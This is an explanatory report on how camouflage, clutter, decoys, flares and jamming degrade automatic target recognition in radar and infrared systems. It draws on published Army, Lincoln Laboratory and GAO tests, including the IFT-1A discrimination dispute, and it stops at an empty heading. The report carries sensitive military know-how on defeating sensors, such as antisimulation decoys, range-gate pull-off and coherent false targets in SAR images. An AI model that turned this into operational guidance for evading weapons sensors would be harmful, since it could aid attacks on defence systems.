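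Each column contains about 250 images of a single tank from different angles. These are enough to measure how the result varies with angle, but they provide very little evidence about the effect of fuel drums on T-72s in general. Other differences between the two tanks could also have contributed to the result. It may not carry over to other vehicles, because Worrell and colleagues found large differences between vehicles of the same type only for some targets.

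Partial cover was harder to test because no real SAR images of partly hidden vehicles were publicly available, so Jones and Bhanu simulated it. In a study separate from their work on turned turrets, they took the strongest reflections in an image and deleted some, starting from one side, as a tree line would hide the rear of a tank that had backed into it. They then added the same number of random reflections to represent whatever was covering the vehicle.

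Their recogniser compares pairs of reflections. Each pair whose spacing and brightness agree with a stored vehicle counts as one vote for that vehicle. If n of the original reflections survive, they form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of votes falls much faster than the visible part of the vehicle. With 40 reflections to start with, the formula gives:

| Share of vehicle hidden | Reflections left | Votes for the correct vehicle |
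|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 780 |
| 50% | 20 | 190 |
| 70% | 12 | 66 |
| 80% | 8 | 28 |

Sixty-six votes were still enough when the system only had to choose between four known vehicles. With 70% of the reflections hidden, it chose correctly in 3,410 of 3,420 images from the MSTAR dataset. Earlier published tests of other methods typically hid no more than 25% of the vehicle.

The result was less impressive once the system also had to reject a vehicle it did not know, called a confuser. Jones and Bhanu used a BRDM-2, a Soviet armoured vehicle. When it was also 70% hidden, requiring at least 65 votes for an identification kept it out in all but 6 of 243 images. In practice, a known vehicle may be behind trees while the confuser stands in the open, where more of its reflections can match by chance. Jones and Bhanu estimated that rejecting a fully visible confuser would mean raising the minimum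 to about 200 votes, which a known vehicle gets only if no more than about half of it is hidden.

Even 50% is probably optimistic for real cover. The number of votes in the test followed the formula closely, so the surviving reflections must have been almost exactly where the stored model had them. Real foliage could weaken these reflections or blur their positions. Jones and Bhanu did test random position errors, and found that the system tolerated errors of about one pixel at up to 70% cover.

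Two changes together lowered recognition more than either did alone. In simulated images, an earlier version of the system was almost perfect with up to 60% of an otherwise unchanged vehicle hidden. With the tanks' turrets turned 90 degrees and a missile launcher's missile raised, it recognised only 70% of the vehicles when 30% of each was hidden. Most other tests changed one thing at a time, so they could not show how changes interact.

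### Clutter

Clutter was a serious problem for thermal recognisers from the start. According to Ratches and colleagues, the systems of the early 1980s detected at most 70% of targets in low clutter and could tell vehicle types apart little better than by guessing. The Army's tests of 1984 and 1986 used scenes with no clutter because the false alarm rates were so high. Template matching later raised detection to about 80% in low to medium clutter, but false alarms remained frequent.

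Clutter lowered the highest achievable detection rate of one of these template matchers by up to 40%. High clutter hurt detection in both sharp and blurred images. Ratches and colleagues explain that a sharp image contains more detail, both within the target and where it meets neighbouring objects, which makes it harder for the algorithm to determine where the target ends.

The Army also gave the same images to recognisers and human observers. The clutter was fairly mild, and the table shows average results.

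| | Recognisers | Human observers |
|---|---|---|
| Targets detected | 69% | 68% |
| False alarms per square degree | 8.2 | 0.23 |
| Correct type, three choices | 71% | 66% |
| Correct type, eight choices | 29% | 59% |

The recognisers found as many targets as people did, but with 35 times as many false alarms. Some of this difference may come from the instructions, since experimenters have usually told human observers to respond only when very sure. The instructions would not explain the last row, where the recognisers named the right type out of eight only a little over twice as often as the 12.5% expected from guessing. They named the M60 tank correctly 17% of the time, compared with 77% for the observers. People and machines also confused different vehicles, so a crew cannot tell how well a disguise works on software by showing it to a soldier.

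Nobody had a good way to measure clutter. Trained observers rated scenes as low, medium or high, and attempts to find a formula had failed. One difficulty is that clutter depends on the target. In a thermal image of the US desert, cacti look like people but little looks like a car, so the scene has high clutter for someone searching for people and low clutter for someone searching for vehicles. A result for "high clutter" is therefore hard to apply to another place or target.

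For SAR, the 1995 Lincoln test counted man-made and natural false alarms separately.

| Radar image and type of clutter | After prescreening | After discrimination | After classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full polarisation, man-made | 1,760 | 444 | 4 |
| Full polarisation, natural | 1,697 | 265 | 2 |
| Single polarisation, man-made | 2,266 | 1,928 | 83 |
| Single polarisation, natural | 6,473 | 1,830 | 146 |

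Man-made objects are hard to reject at the discrimination stage because they share the properties that the software uses to recognise vehicles. Buildings, cars and railways have flat surfaces and sharp edges. Where two surfaces meet at a right angle, they send a strong echo straight back to the radar, which produces a few very bright points close together, as on a tank. In the 1993 study, Novak and colleagues calculated a fractal dimension of 1.25 for the roof of a house and 0.29 for a tree, so a test for compact groups of bright points will remove the tree but keep the house.

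Size helps distinguish buildings from tanks, because most buildings are too large. Polarisation helps too, because the way an echo has bounced affects each channel differently. Without the extra polarisation channels, the discriminator rejected 72% of the natural false alarms but only 15% of the man-made ones. The template classifier then did slightly better on the remaining man-made objects than on the remaining natural ones. Man-made clutter is therefore a problem mostly for features that separate natural from man-made objects, and much less for templates of a specific vehicle.

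In 1995, Novak and colleagues used an extra 18 square kilometres around Ayer, Massachusetts, that consisted almost entirely of man-made objects. The prescreener reported about 230 false alarms per square kilometre there, nearly four times as many as in the main test area. The later stages removed all but three of these 4,133 false alarms. Parking vehicles among buildings might therefore overload a simple detector but have little effect on a full system with sharp, fully polarised images. The test did not measure whether the buildings would also have hidden real tanks.

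Confuser vehicles are the hardest man-made clutter to distinguish from targets because they are roughly the same size and shape. The 1997 Lincoln test used the HMMWV and the M35 truck as confusers.

| Resolution | HMMWV images correctly rejected | M35 images correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 77% | 98% |
| 0.5 m | 25% | 95% |
| 1 m | 9% | 69% |

At 0.5 metres, averaging the two vehicles' rejection rates would give about 60%, which isn't accurate for either vehicle. Novak and colleagues recovered some of the loss by sharpening the images. At 1 metre, this raised the number of confuser images the system rejected from 197 to 323 out of 499. A second sensor can also help. Ratches and colleagues report that adding a laser or millimetre-wave radar to a thermal camera cut false alarms by almost a factor of ten in one desert test.

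### When the opponent chooses the conditions

Testers chose all these conditions, and no opponent adjusted to the recogniser. Bhanu had criticised the algorithms of 1986 for not allowing for countermeasures, and wanted test databases to include decoys, cold targets and partly hidden ones. Such databases test a recogniser on a fixed set of difficult images, but an opponent can keep looking for more difficult ones.

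An independent evaluator can stop developers from tuning a system to the test images, but an opponent can still choose the test conditions in which the system performs worst. Ross and Mossing (1999) describe how the MSTAR programme came to understand which aspects of independence matter in an evaluation.

The 1997 figures show how much an opponent could gain just by choosing among vehicles like those already in the test. At 0.3 metres, the classifier correctly named 92% of the images of the two unfamiliar T-72s. If every tank had carried fuel drums like the first one, the expected figure would have been 85%. Similarly, an opponent who wanted false alarms would get many more from vehicles like the HMMWV than from trucks like the M35.

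Jones and Bhanu simulated an unknown tank beside a T-80 and imaged the pair from 360 directions. The system failed to recognise the T-80 in only eight images, or about 2%. Most failures occurred when the other tank stood side-on between the T-80 and the radar. An opponent who knew where the radar would be could park the tanks that way every time, and the failure rate would then be far higher than 2%.

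But an opponent has to find these weaknesses first. Armies can't normally see the output of an enemy's recogniser, and some of the weaknesses are not obvious. Few people would have guessed that fuel drums affect recognition while side skirts hardly do. The effect of contrast is easier to work out, because the physics is public and an army can measure its own vehicles with its own sensors. It is therefore more reasonable to expect opponents to exploit low contrast and cover than to expect them to find the one configuration that defeats a particular template.

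Despite these limits, the 1993 camouflage result indicates the least an opponent could achieve. An opponent with the same camouflage and equal skill in using it could repeat what the testers did. Against that recogniser with those thresholds, detection should then be no better than about 70%, give or take seven points for chance if the 162 targets were independent. If the opponent adapted, detection could only fall further. This argument doesn't need the missing fair baseline, because it uses the detection rate itself and not the difference from 100%.

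The argument assumes that the recogniser stays the same. Its designers had trained it only on bare vehicles, but they could also respond to camouflage. The 1995 system comes closest to showing such a response. Novak and colleagues chose its features using netted vehicles, and it detected 90% of them. Nobody then changed the nets to see whether the improvement would last.

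## How did decoys defeat recognisers?

Decoys, unlike camouflage, can protect a vehicle even when the recogniser reports it correctly, because one true report is of little use among several false ones. An opponent can make a false object look like the target, which writers on missile defence call simulation, or make the real target look like the decoys, which they call antisimulation.

### Copying the target or simplifying it

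A decoy that simulates a target has to reproduce only what the sensor measures. *Decoy and Deception Techniques* (Leland and Hanshaw, 1981) surveyed the decoys that a US Army laboratory had developed or evaluated in the 1970s. One of the simplest was a folding radar reflector that weighed about a pound and cost $40. It gave a radar return equivalent to a tank's but did not look like a tank. A contrast detector would probably have reported it, but a template classifier with sharp images might not have, because a tank appears in such images as a pattern of many bright points.

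Decoys that must fool several sensors cost much more. A set of inflatable decoys for a HAWK air-defence missile unit imitated nine pieces of equipment, including their radar echoes and the heat of a running generator. It cost $53,000 in 1975, and seven soldiers needed 77 minutes to set it up. The Army's Air Defense Board found it effective but not durable enough for field use.

Antisimulation can avoid much of this expense by disguising the real equipment so that its signature is simple enough for a cheap decoy to match. Leland and Hanshaw call it "a variation of the shell-pea game", in which a pea lies under one of several identical shells. For the Kiowa, a scout helicopter, the estimated production cost was $250 for the disguise and $381 for the decoy. Observers could not tell the disguised helicopter from the decoy by eye, even at 300 metres.

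The decoy only had to look like a disguised Kiowa, not an undisguised one, and the designers controlled how both the decoy and the disguised helicopter looked. A recogniser might detect that neither object looks like a normal helicopter, but this would not help it tell the decoy from the real one. Leland and Hanshaw also suggest putting an ordinary camouflage net over empty ground. If the real vehicles are under nets too, the empty net is a good copy of them, except for anything that shows through.

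Real vehicles can also serve as decoys. Only units with the nuclear-capable Lance missile used a certain long-bed truck, which identified them on the road. Leland and Hanshaw propose making these trucks look like common ones, so that every ordinary truck in the area would help to hide the Lance unit at no extra cost.

The evidence for these disguises is limited. The Kiowa comparison involved only human eyesight, and many of the other designs never progressed beyond a feasibility model. Leland and Hanshaw write that the Army's users had not expressed a need for most of them, including the disguise kits. The survey is good evidence that an army could build the designs, but it gives little reason to think an army would use them.

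### Why most reports can be false

Suppose an area contains one target and nine decoys. A recogniser has a 90% chance of accepting the target and a 20% chance of accepting each decoy. On average it accepts 0.9 targets and 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 decoys, so only 0.9 of every 2.7 accepted objects, or one in three, is expected to be real. In general, if a is the chance of accepting the target, d the chance of accepting each decoy and n the number of decoys, the real share is

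a / (a + n × d)

The table uses invented numbers to show what happens to the same nine decoys and one target if the opponent improves the decoys or disguises the target.

| Situation | Chance of accepting the target | Chance of accepting each decoy | Decoys accepted on average | Real share of accepted objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 90% | 20% | 1.8 | 33% |
| More convincing decoys | 90% | 60% | 5.4 | 14% |
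| Disguised target, same decoys | 30% | 20% | 1.8 | 14% |
| Disguised target, lower threshold | 90% | 80% | 7.2 | 11% |

Making the decoys three times as convincing lowers the real share as much as disguising the target to be a third as recognisable, because the share depends only on the ratio of the two chances and the number of decoys. Disguising the target also makes the recogniser miss it 70% of the time. Lowering the threshold recovers the target but also lets in most of the decoys, because they look much like the disguised target. With a real share of 11%, the recogniser does little better than picking one of the ten objects at random.

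The number of decoys matters just as much, and the image of a single object gives no information about it. If developers tested the original recogniser on equal numbers of targets and decoys, 82% of the objects it accepted would be real targets. With nine decoys for every target, only 33% would be, even though the recogniser could tell targets from decoys just as well.

These figures are averages, and identical decoys are likely to fool a recogniser together or not at all. In the extreme case, it would accept none of the nine decoys 80% of the time and all nine the other 20%. An operator might then trust the system after several days when it rejected every decoy, and be overwhelmed by false targets on the next.

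Decoys are also cheap compared with what they imitate. Blanks (1994), in *An Effectiveness Analysis of the Tactical Employment of Decoys*, quotes 1987 press figures of about $3,500 for an M1 tank decoy and $3 million for a new M1. By his own figures, the Army spent about $7.5 million to field roughly 1,200 decoys, or $6,250 each, though this may include more than manufacture. Even at the higher price, one tank costs as much as 480 decoys.

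Whether decoys drain an enemy's budget depends on their price relative to the price of a shot. In the starting example, an enemy who fires once at every accepted object wastes 1.8 shots on average. Nine decoys at $6,250 each cost $56,250, so they cost the enemy more than their owner if a shot costs over $31,250. This comparison leaves out the main benefit, that the real tank may survive while the enemy shoots at something else, and the work of carrying and setting up the decoys. Blanks, who commanded a tank company, writes that most of his fellow commanders kept their decoys sealed in the supply room.

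More decoys did not help in war games that Blanks reports, although the formula alone implies that they always should. The Army ran the games with a computer model called Janus. A defending American force lost an average of 23 tanks with one decoy per tank but 30 with four decoys per tank, and it destroyed slightly fewer enemy vehicles with four. Blanks suggests that the attackers noticed the decoys sooner when there were so many. That is a guess about how a computer model behaved, but it fits the Army's warning that a poor decoy prompts an enemy to search harder.

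### The 1993 decoy test

The M1 decoy that Blanks priced was the Multispectral Close Combat Decoy, a flat imitation of the tank with thermal and radar signatures. According to Blanks, testers at Fort Knox noted that its signatures were often more realistic than those of actual vehicles. A decoy can seem more realistic because an observer compares what is in the sight with an idea of what a tank should look like, and a real tank may be cold, dirty or half hidden. Template matching has the same weakness, since a decoy that closely matches the stored image can score better than a real tank that doesn't.

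In spring 1993, the Army tested decoys of the M1 tank and the Bradley infantry fighting vehicle at Fort Hunter Liggett in California. BRTRC's *Deception Algorithm* (1994), a contractor's report to the Army, describes the test. In one part, observers looked at rows of decoys through standard visual and thermal sights, by day and by night, giving 50 to 100 valid samples for each combination of range, sight and lighting. In the other part, a platoon of M1s defended against a larger attacking force in mock battles, with and without decoys.

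The attackers directed a large fraction of their engagements at decoys or at false targets, regardless of how well the crews could tell real tanks from decoys. BRTRC therefore separated what a crew believes about an object from whether it fires. For a decoy that the crew has detected, the chance of being fired at is

P(fire) = P(R) × P(fire | R) + P(D) × P(fire | D) + P(U) × P(fire | U)

where R, D and U mean that the crew has labelled the object "real", "decoy" or "unknown".

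The measured probabilities are in a classified annex, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose crews label a decoy "real" 50% of the time, "decoy" 30% and "unknown" 20%, and fire at 60% of the objects they label "real", 20% of those they label "decoy" and 40% of those they label "unknown". The chance of firing at the decoy is then 0.30 + 0.06 + 0.08, or 44%. If the crews labelled every decoy correctly, they would still fire at 20% of them, so better recognition alone can't remove all the waste. The same calculation applies to real tanks, where mislabelling a tank as a decoy can save it from being shot at.

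BRTRC's main result is that decoys can raise the loss exchange ratio, meaning enemy losses divided by one's own, by 20 to 50%. This range comes from computer modelling, not directly from the mock battles. BRTRC checked its method against the battles and came within about 5% of the actual ratio, but the method's probabilities came from the same 1993 test, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. The Janus results that Blanks reports imply an improvement of 28%, from 3.5 to 4.4 enemy vehicles per tank lost, but they predate the test, when modellers had to estimate how convincing a decoy was.

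The sample sizes were also small. For the attackers' tanks they ranged from 2 to 60 per category, which BRTRC considered acceptable. It discarded the results for the attackers' infantry fighting vehicles as too weak. The test is still better evidence than most wartime claims about decoys, such as those from Kosovo in 1999, because the testers knew which objects were real.

The result did not involve recognition software, so applying it to ATR requires some inference. Crews could label an object "decoy", whereas the template classifier from Lincoln Laboratory could only choose a vehicle type or "unknown". Crews can also learn during a battle. BRTRC describes how an attacking force gradually works out which of its targets are decoys, and a crew that has examined one closely can warn the others. A recogniser with fixed templates would not learn from earlier decoys. It could reject a decoy only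 through a difference that its features or templates already captured, whether or not the designers had decoys in mind.

Defenders can respond by measuring something the decoy does not copy. Bergman, in *The Utility of Hyperspectral Data to Detect and Discriminate Actual and Decoy Target Vehicles*, found that hyperspectral images could separate real HMMWVs from decoys in natural grass. A hyperspectral camera records many narrow bands of wavelengths, so it can distinguish materials that look the same colour. One technique Bergman tested, the spectral angle mapper, had an advantage in avoiding misidentifications. It compares each pixel's spectrum with a reference spectrum, so defenders need a suitable reference beforehand. It would also be much less useful against antisimulation, because a real vehicle under the same covering as the decoy would have much the same spectrum.

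Movement may also help tell real targets from decoys, since most of the decoys in the 1981 survey stood still. But Leland and Hanshaw already describe a prototype reflector that looked to a radar like a large moving target. It was neither cheap nor easy to deploy in large numbers, so defenders who look for movement at least make decoys more expensive.

### Flares and flare rejection

Early heat-seeking missiles steered towards a strong infrared source in view without forming an image of it, so a flare could decoy them even if it resembled an aircraft only in brightness.

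Foreign Technology Division's *Have Cargo Captive Flight Tests* (1974), a declassified US Air Force report, gives results from trials in the winter of 1970–71. An F-4 fighter carried the seekers of two missiles, the American Falcon and the Soviet Atoll, one or five miles behind a B-52 bomber. Once the seekers were tracking it, the bomber released one, two or three flares, then turned 40 degrees and climbed. The fighter flew straight on while a crew member watched how the seekers reacted.

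The flares drew the seekers away in every valid test except one. In that test, the bomber released a single flare that burned poorly, and the Falcon did not follow it.

This near-perfect result depended on favourable conditions. The bombers' exhaust was fairly cool, and a flare was about ten times as intense as the bomber in the Atoll's infrared band and about four times as intense in the Falcon's. Hotter exhaust would have reduced the flares' advantage. At the trials' exhaust temperature of 420°C, a bomber emitted an estimated 140 to 160 watts per steradian in the Atoll's band, whereas the Air Force had measured 400 from a B-52G at 500°C.

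Tests also counted only if the seeker was working and tracking the bomber when the flare dropped, and the Atoll often had trouble locking on at five miles. Nobody fired a missile, so the trials measured whether a seeker turned towards the flare, but not how far the missile would have missed the bomber.

A seeker that measured both bands could have rejected these flares, however bright they were, by comparing their intensity in each. By the same figures, the flare was about 10 times as intense as the bomber in the Atoll's band and 4 times as intense in the Falcon's, so its ratio between the bands was 2.5 times the bomber's. Flares burn hotter than jet exhaust, and hotter sources emit relatively more at shorter wavelengths, where the Atoll's band lies. The seekers in the trials followed the flares, so evidently neither made this comparison.

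Later missiles used two-band comparisons and checked for other differences between flares and aircraft. A flare reaches full brightness almost at once and slows down quickly after leaving the aircraft. Seekers that form an image can also compare size and shape. All these methods build knowledge of decoys into the seeker, whereas the early designs contained only a crude description of the target.

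Flare designers responded by making flares more like aircraft. Some later flares have a spectrum closer to an aircraft's, and others keep up with the aircraft for longer. A rule that rejected every flare of one generation may therefore accept those of the next, and making the rule stricter would not fix this.

Stricter rules also reject more real targets. An aircraft that lights its afterburner brightens suddenly, much as if it had released a flare. Some seekers respond to a sudden flash by briefly ignoring new measurements and tracking as if the aircraft will stay on its course. They share a weakness with the "coasting" tracker in Bhanu's survey, which loses a target that changes its velocity while out of view.

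Armed forces publish very little about how well flare rejection works in trials. The public record therefore supports a strong claim about early seekers but only a general one about later seekers, which is that their flare rejection works to the extent that the designers correctly predicted how flares would behave.

### Missile defence and the IFT-1A dispute

Decoys are particularly useful in space because, with no air to slow light objects, a balloon can travel alongside a heavy warhead for most of its flight. An opponent can also put the warhead inside a balloon and release empty balloons with it, which is the standard example of antisimulation in writing on missile defence.

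In June 1997, the US Department of Defense tested an infrared sensor for a "kill vehicle", an interceptor that destroys a warhead by colliding with it above the atmosphere. In the test, called Integrated Flight Test 1A (IFT-1A), a rocket carried the sensor, built by Boeing, to where it could observe a mock warhead and various decoys for tens of seconds. The test did not include an attempt at interception. The contractor TRW later ran its discrimination software on the recorded signals and reported that it had picked out the mock warhead.

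Two critics disputed this. Nira Schwartz, an engineer whom TRW had fired in 1996, alleged in a lawsuit that the company had misrepresented what its software could do. Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, alleged in 2000 that the objects showed no differences the sensor could use to tell them apart and that the contractors had tampered with the data. He argued that the simplest decoys could defeat the system.

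The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates programmes for the US Congress, published two reviews on the same day in 2002, both with the main title *Missile Defense*. The review for Senator Charles Grassley and Representative Howard Berman covers Schwartz's allegations, and the one for Representative Edward Markey covers Postol's.

TRW's software depended on what engineers called reference data. The process went as follows.

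1. TRW ran 1,000 simulations to predict the infrared features that each object in the test would display.
2. The software extracted features from the signals that the sensor had recorded.
3. It compared them with the features it had been told to expect from each type of object at that point in the flight.
4. It ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the mock warhead.

So the software had descriptions of the kinds of object present and had to work out which was which. This is much easier than finding a warhead among objects that nobody has described. But an error in the predictions can then cause a wrong choice even if the sensor works perfectly.

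The sensor also had faults in this test. It did not cool to the intended temperature, its power supply created noise, and it often detected targets that were not there. Boeing and TRW reported these faults but still called the test a "success" and the sensor's performance "excellent". A Boeing engineer tracked the objects by hand for the analysis, which matters because the false detections could have overwhelmed automatic tracking.

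The contractors disclosed in April 1998 that TRW had based its claim of success on only about a third of the recorded signals. Most of the missing signals came from early in the flight, when changes in the sensor's temperature interrupted tracking. The contractors also left out the last few seconds. Government reviewers wrote that this was because objects were leaving the sensor's view, but GAO found that the gap began several seconds before that happened. Boeing instead said that the objects were blurring as the sensor flew past, but GAO could not confirm that this accounted for all the omitted signals.

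When TRW analysed a few more seconds of data, the software began to rank one decoy higher, though it still ranked the mock warhead first. GAO could not determine whether another object would have ranked first if TRW had included any remaining usable data.

The contractors recognised that the same rise in rank could make the software choose the wrong object in a planned interception test. According to GAO, TRW changed the model that produced the reference data, and the new data gave the mock warhead more weight. This was a reasonable repair for an experimental system, but TRW made it knowing which object was the mock warhead, which nobody would know during a real attack.

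Two groups checked the software for the government. Nichols Research Corporation was a support contractor to the office that managed the interceptor. The Phase One Engineering Team consisted of scientists from federally funded research centres.

| | Nichols | Phase One Engineering Team |
|---|---|---|
| What it tested | TRW's actual software | Its own version of the software's critical functions |
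| Signals | 48 simulated cases with simple threats | The third of the IFT-1A signals that TRW had used, already processed by Boeing and TRW |
| Knowledge of the objects | Perfect reference data | Reference data built from 200 of TRW's simulations |
| Result | Met Boeing's requirements in 45 cases | Essentially the same as TRW's |

The software had its 45 successes out of 48 when its information about the decoys was perfect. Nichols did not try the set of decoys from IFT-1A, because that set was more complex than the threat the contractors had to design for. The Phase One team called the software well designed but fragile, because it was unlikely to work well if the reference data did not closely match the signals from the real objects. The team also warned that such accurate data might not always be available.

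GAO concluded that neither group had proved or disproved TRW's claim about the flight, because Nichols had not used the flight data and the Phase One team had relied on data from the contractors. A member of the team replied that relying on the contractors' data was appropriate, since Schwartz had not accused them of tampering with the raw data or using inappropriate reference data. That is a fair answer to Schwartz's allegations but not to Postol's, because he did allege tampering.

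Mike Munn, a former chief scientist for missile defence at Lockheed, gave GAO a view between TRW's and Postol's. He agreed that a warhead and decoys in space probably differ in the infrared, but said people may not fully understand or be able to predict these differences. He said reliable discrimination requires accurate predictions as well as accurate measurements. If he was right, Postol's claim that there were no usable differences was too strong, but the software could still fail against an unfamiliar set of decoys.

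Officials defended the flight as an experiment to reduce risk in later tests, and said it was never meant to show that the sensor met its requirements. Experts hired by GAO found that the cooling fault had shortened the sensor's detection range by only about 7%, though they did not study how the fault affected discrimination. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Antimissile Test Report Faulted*, GAO found no fraud, and the Pentagon and the contractors called its findings irrelevant because the Department of Defense had since chosen a different design.

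The design change makes the results a poor guide to the system the US later built, but it does not remove the need to predict what the objects will look like, which Munn described as a requirement for discrimination in general. A new design would need its own tests against decoys that its developers had not described to it in advance.

The early interception tests used only one decoy, a large balloon. Postol alleged that officials had reduced the number of decoys to hide the sensor's weakness. The officials told GAO that they had followed the advice of an independent panel, which considered hitting a warhead difficult enough without decoys. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Assessment* of the programme accepted that such limits may be appropriate early on, but argued that the tests therefore showed little about performance under realistic conditions. With one warhead and one balloon, even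 a random choice between them would be right half the time.

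## How does jamming hide targets or create false ones?

A jammer sends energy into a sensor, so it can hide a target without covering it or create a false one without a physical decoy. Noise jamming hides the target's echo with a stronger random signal, and deceptive jamming sends signals that resemble real echoes. The US Navy's *Electronic Warfare and Radar Systems Engineering Handbook* (Naval Air Warfare Center Weapons Division, 2012) calls the first method "concealment" and the second "forgery". Officially, only the noise method counts as jamming, but engineers use the word for both.

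### Noise jamming and the jamming equation

A jammer has limited power and can concentrate it on one frequency or spread it over many. *Reading — Electromagnetic Attack*, from a 2026 US Air Force Academy course, describes the trade-off. Spot jamming puts all the power into a narrow band, but a radar can escape it by changing frequency. Barrage jamming covers every frequency the radar might use, but only the power inside the receiver's current band has any effect. If the radar has 20 channels, each receives one-twentieth of the power it would get from a spot jammer aimed at it. A jammer can also sweep a narrow band across the whole range, but it then jams each channel only part of the time.

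Whether the noise hides the target depends on the ratio of jamming power to echo power at the receiver. For a jammer that the target itself carries, and whose bandwidth equals the receiver's, the ratio is

J/S = (Pj × Gj × 4πR²) / (Pt × Gt × σ)

- J is the jamming power that reaches the receiver, and S is the power of the target's echo.
- Pj is the jammer's transmitted power. Gj is its antenna gain, which measures how strongly the antenna concentrates that power towards the radar.
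- Pt and Gt are the transmitted power and antenna gain of the radar.
- R is the distance between the radar and the target.
- σ is the target's radar cross-section, an area that measures how strongly it reflects energy back to the radar. (It has nothing to do with the standard deviation in the contrast detector, which has the same symbol.)

The equation follows from how radio energy spreads. At distance R, a transmitter's power has spread over a sphere of area 4πR². The jamming makes this journey once, so a receiving antenna with collecting area A picks up

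J = Pj × Gj × A / (4πR²)

The echo makes the journey twice, out to the target and back:

S = Pt × Gt × σ × A / (4πR²)²

Dividing J by S cancels A and one of the two factors of 4πR², which leaves R² in the numerator. The table shows the effect for a hypothetical jammer whose signal is 160 times as strong as the echo at 40 km.

| Distance | Jamming received | Echo received | J/S |
|---|---|---|---|
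| 40 km | 160 | 1 | 160 |
| 20 km | 640 | 16 | 40 |
| 10 km | 2,560 | 256 | 10 |
| 5 km | 10,240 | 4,096 | 2.5 |

Each time the distance halves, the jamming becomes 4 times as strong and the echo 16 times, so the ratio of jamming to echo falls to a quarter. At some distance, called the burn-through range, the radar detects the target despite the noise. According to USAFA, a modern radar that measures speed as well as distance can work even when the jamming is about 10 times as strong as the echo. Such a radar would detect this target from 10 km, whereas one that needed the echo to match the jamming would have to get within 3.2 km.

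A smaller radar cross-section (σ) weakens the target's echo, which makes jamming more effective. If signature management cut σ to a tenth, every ratio in the table would be ten times as high, and the burn-through range would shrink from 10 km to 3.2 km. Camouflage and jamming together can therefore achieve more than separate tests of each would suggest.

The equation changes if the jammer stays at a fixed distance while the target approaches the radar. The jamming stays constant as the echo grows, so halving the target's distance cuts the ratio of jamming to echo to a sixteenth. A distant jammer also needs much more power.

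Noise also reveals the direction of the target that transmits it, although it prevents the radar from measuring the target's distance, as radartutorial.eu's *Self Protection Jammer* explains. Two radars in different places can combine their directions to locate the jammer, and some missiles can home in on it. A noise jammer might hide a tank's image but reveal that something in the area is worth protecting.

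### Copies of the radar's own pulse

The simplest deceptive jammer receives a radar pulse and sends one back after a delay. The radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return, so each microsecond of delay makes the false object appear 150 metres farther away. Early repeaters copied the pulse imperfectly, so a good radar could reject the copy.

Later jammers use digital radio-frequency memory, which records the radar's pulse and retransmits altered copies. USAFA's *Reading — Active Deception* explains that accurate copies matter because a radar uses a matched filter, which strengthens incoming signals that match the pulse it sent. Random noise matches poorly, but a good copy is strengthened as much as a real echo. The jammer can also change the copy's frequency slightly so that the false object seems to move.

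In a survey of defences against deceptive jamming, Calatrava, Tang and Closas (2025) distinguish jamming that creates many false targets from jamming that misleads a radar about the path of one target. In the second case, the radar tracks the target by watching a short interval of distance around it, called the range gate. The jammer sends a copy of the radar's signal that coincides with the target's echo but is stronger, then gradually increases the delay. The gate follows the copy away from the target. When the jammer stops, the gate is empty, and the tracker can only continue along the last path it estimated.

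This does not usually hide the target permanently, because the radar can search for it again. USAFA describes the benefit as time and doubt. That may be enough for an aircraft that has to survive only a few more seconds, but a parked missile launcher needs to stay hidden for longer.

### False objects in SAR images

SAR is harder to jam with noise than the received powers suggest. Doerry and Bickel explain in *Notes on Synthetic Aperture Radar Image Quality* that SAR processes its echoes coherently, which means it uses each echo's phase (its position in the wave cycle) as well as its strength. As the radar moves, the phase of an echo from a fixed point on the ground changes predictably. The processor corrects for this change so that the echoes from that point add up in step.

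If n equal echoes add in phase, their combined amplitude is n times that of one echo, and their power is n² times. Noise has a random phase each time, so its power grows only n times. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore rises by a factor of n. The matched filter has already raised it by a factor equal to the pulse's bandwidth multiplied by its duration.

As an invented example, suppose the matched filter gives a gain of 1,000 and the radar combines 500 pulses, for a total gain over noise of 500,000. The next table compares three jamming signals that each reach the receiver with the same power as a tank's echo.

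| Jamming signal | Brightness in the finished image, compared with the tank |
|---|---|
| Random noise | 1/500,000 |
| Copy of the pulse, with random phase from pulse to pulse | 1/500 |
| Copy whose phase also changes as a real object's would | 1 |

A noise jammer would need 500,000 times as much power as the best copy to produce the same brightness, but it would brighten the whole image instead of a single point. Tang and Wang, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argue that SAR jamming is still a contest of power and that the methods differ only in how they spread the energy over the image.

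An aircraft can weaken a noise jammer's effect by flying closer to it, at some risk, but a satellite cannot leave its orbit to do this.

*Impact of an Electromagnetic Interference on Imaging Capability* (Sedehi, Cristallini and colleagues, 2007) describes noise-like interference as masking the scene with a high, uniform noise level. We can estimate the effect on a contrast detector from the earlier example. There, a tank at 3 dB stood on ground at −15 dB and scored 6.0 against a threshold of 4. If jamming adds noise as strong as the tank's return, the tank's cell rises to about 6 dB and the ground to about 3 dB. With the same standard deviation of 3 dB, the score drops to 1.0. Lowering the threshold enough to detect the tank would also flag about 16% of the background cells if they followed a Gaussian distribution.

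A false object also has to get through the later stages of recognition. A single replayed point has the same limits as the $40 radar reflector. To pass a template classifier that uses sharp images, the jammer would have to create several points with the right spacing and brightness, which depend on the radar's viewing angle.

There is some evidence that outside signals can spoil SAR images. *Spaceborne synthetic aperture radar and noise jamming* (Dumper, Cooper and colleagues, 1997) points to early images from the Japanese satellite JERS, which show interference from radars on land. Nobody needed to aim a signal at the satellite to cause this interference. It shows that the images are vulnerable, but not that an opponent could hide a chosen vehicle.

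Much of the published work on deliberate SAR jamming relies on simulation. Harness and Budge (2014) generated a SAR image of Central Park from the published parameters of Canada's RADARSAT-1 satellite, then simulated noise and false-target jamming at various power levels. *Photonic chip-based Reconfigurable Radar Compound Jamming Signal Generator* (2025) reports simulated images in which jamming produced regular grids of false targets, or clusters displaced to one side of the jammer. Such simulations can test whether the signal processing would produce a false object, but the results depend on how much information about the radar the simulated jammer is given.

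The usual measures of image damage are also a poor guide to how jamming affects recognition. *Performance evaluation of deceptive and noise jamming on SAR focused image*, from researchers in the Egyptian armed forces, compares images with and without jamming by structural similarity and correlation. One convincing false tank changes very few pixels, so the two images could score as almost identical even though a recogniser would report a target that is not there. Light noise over the whole scene could lower the similarity much more without hiding any vehicles.

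### Infrared jammers and the rotating mask

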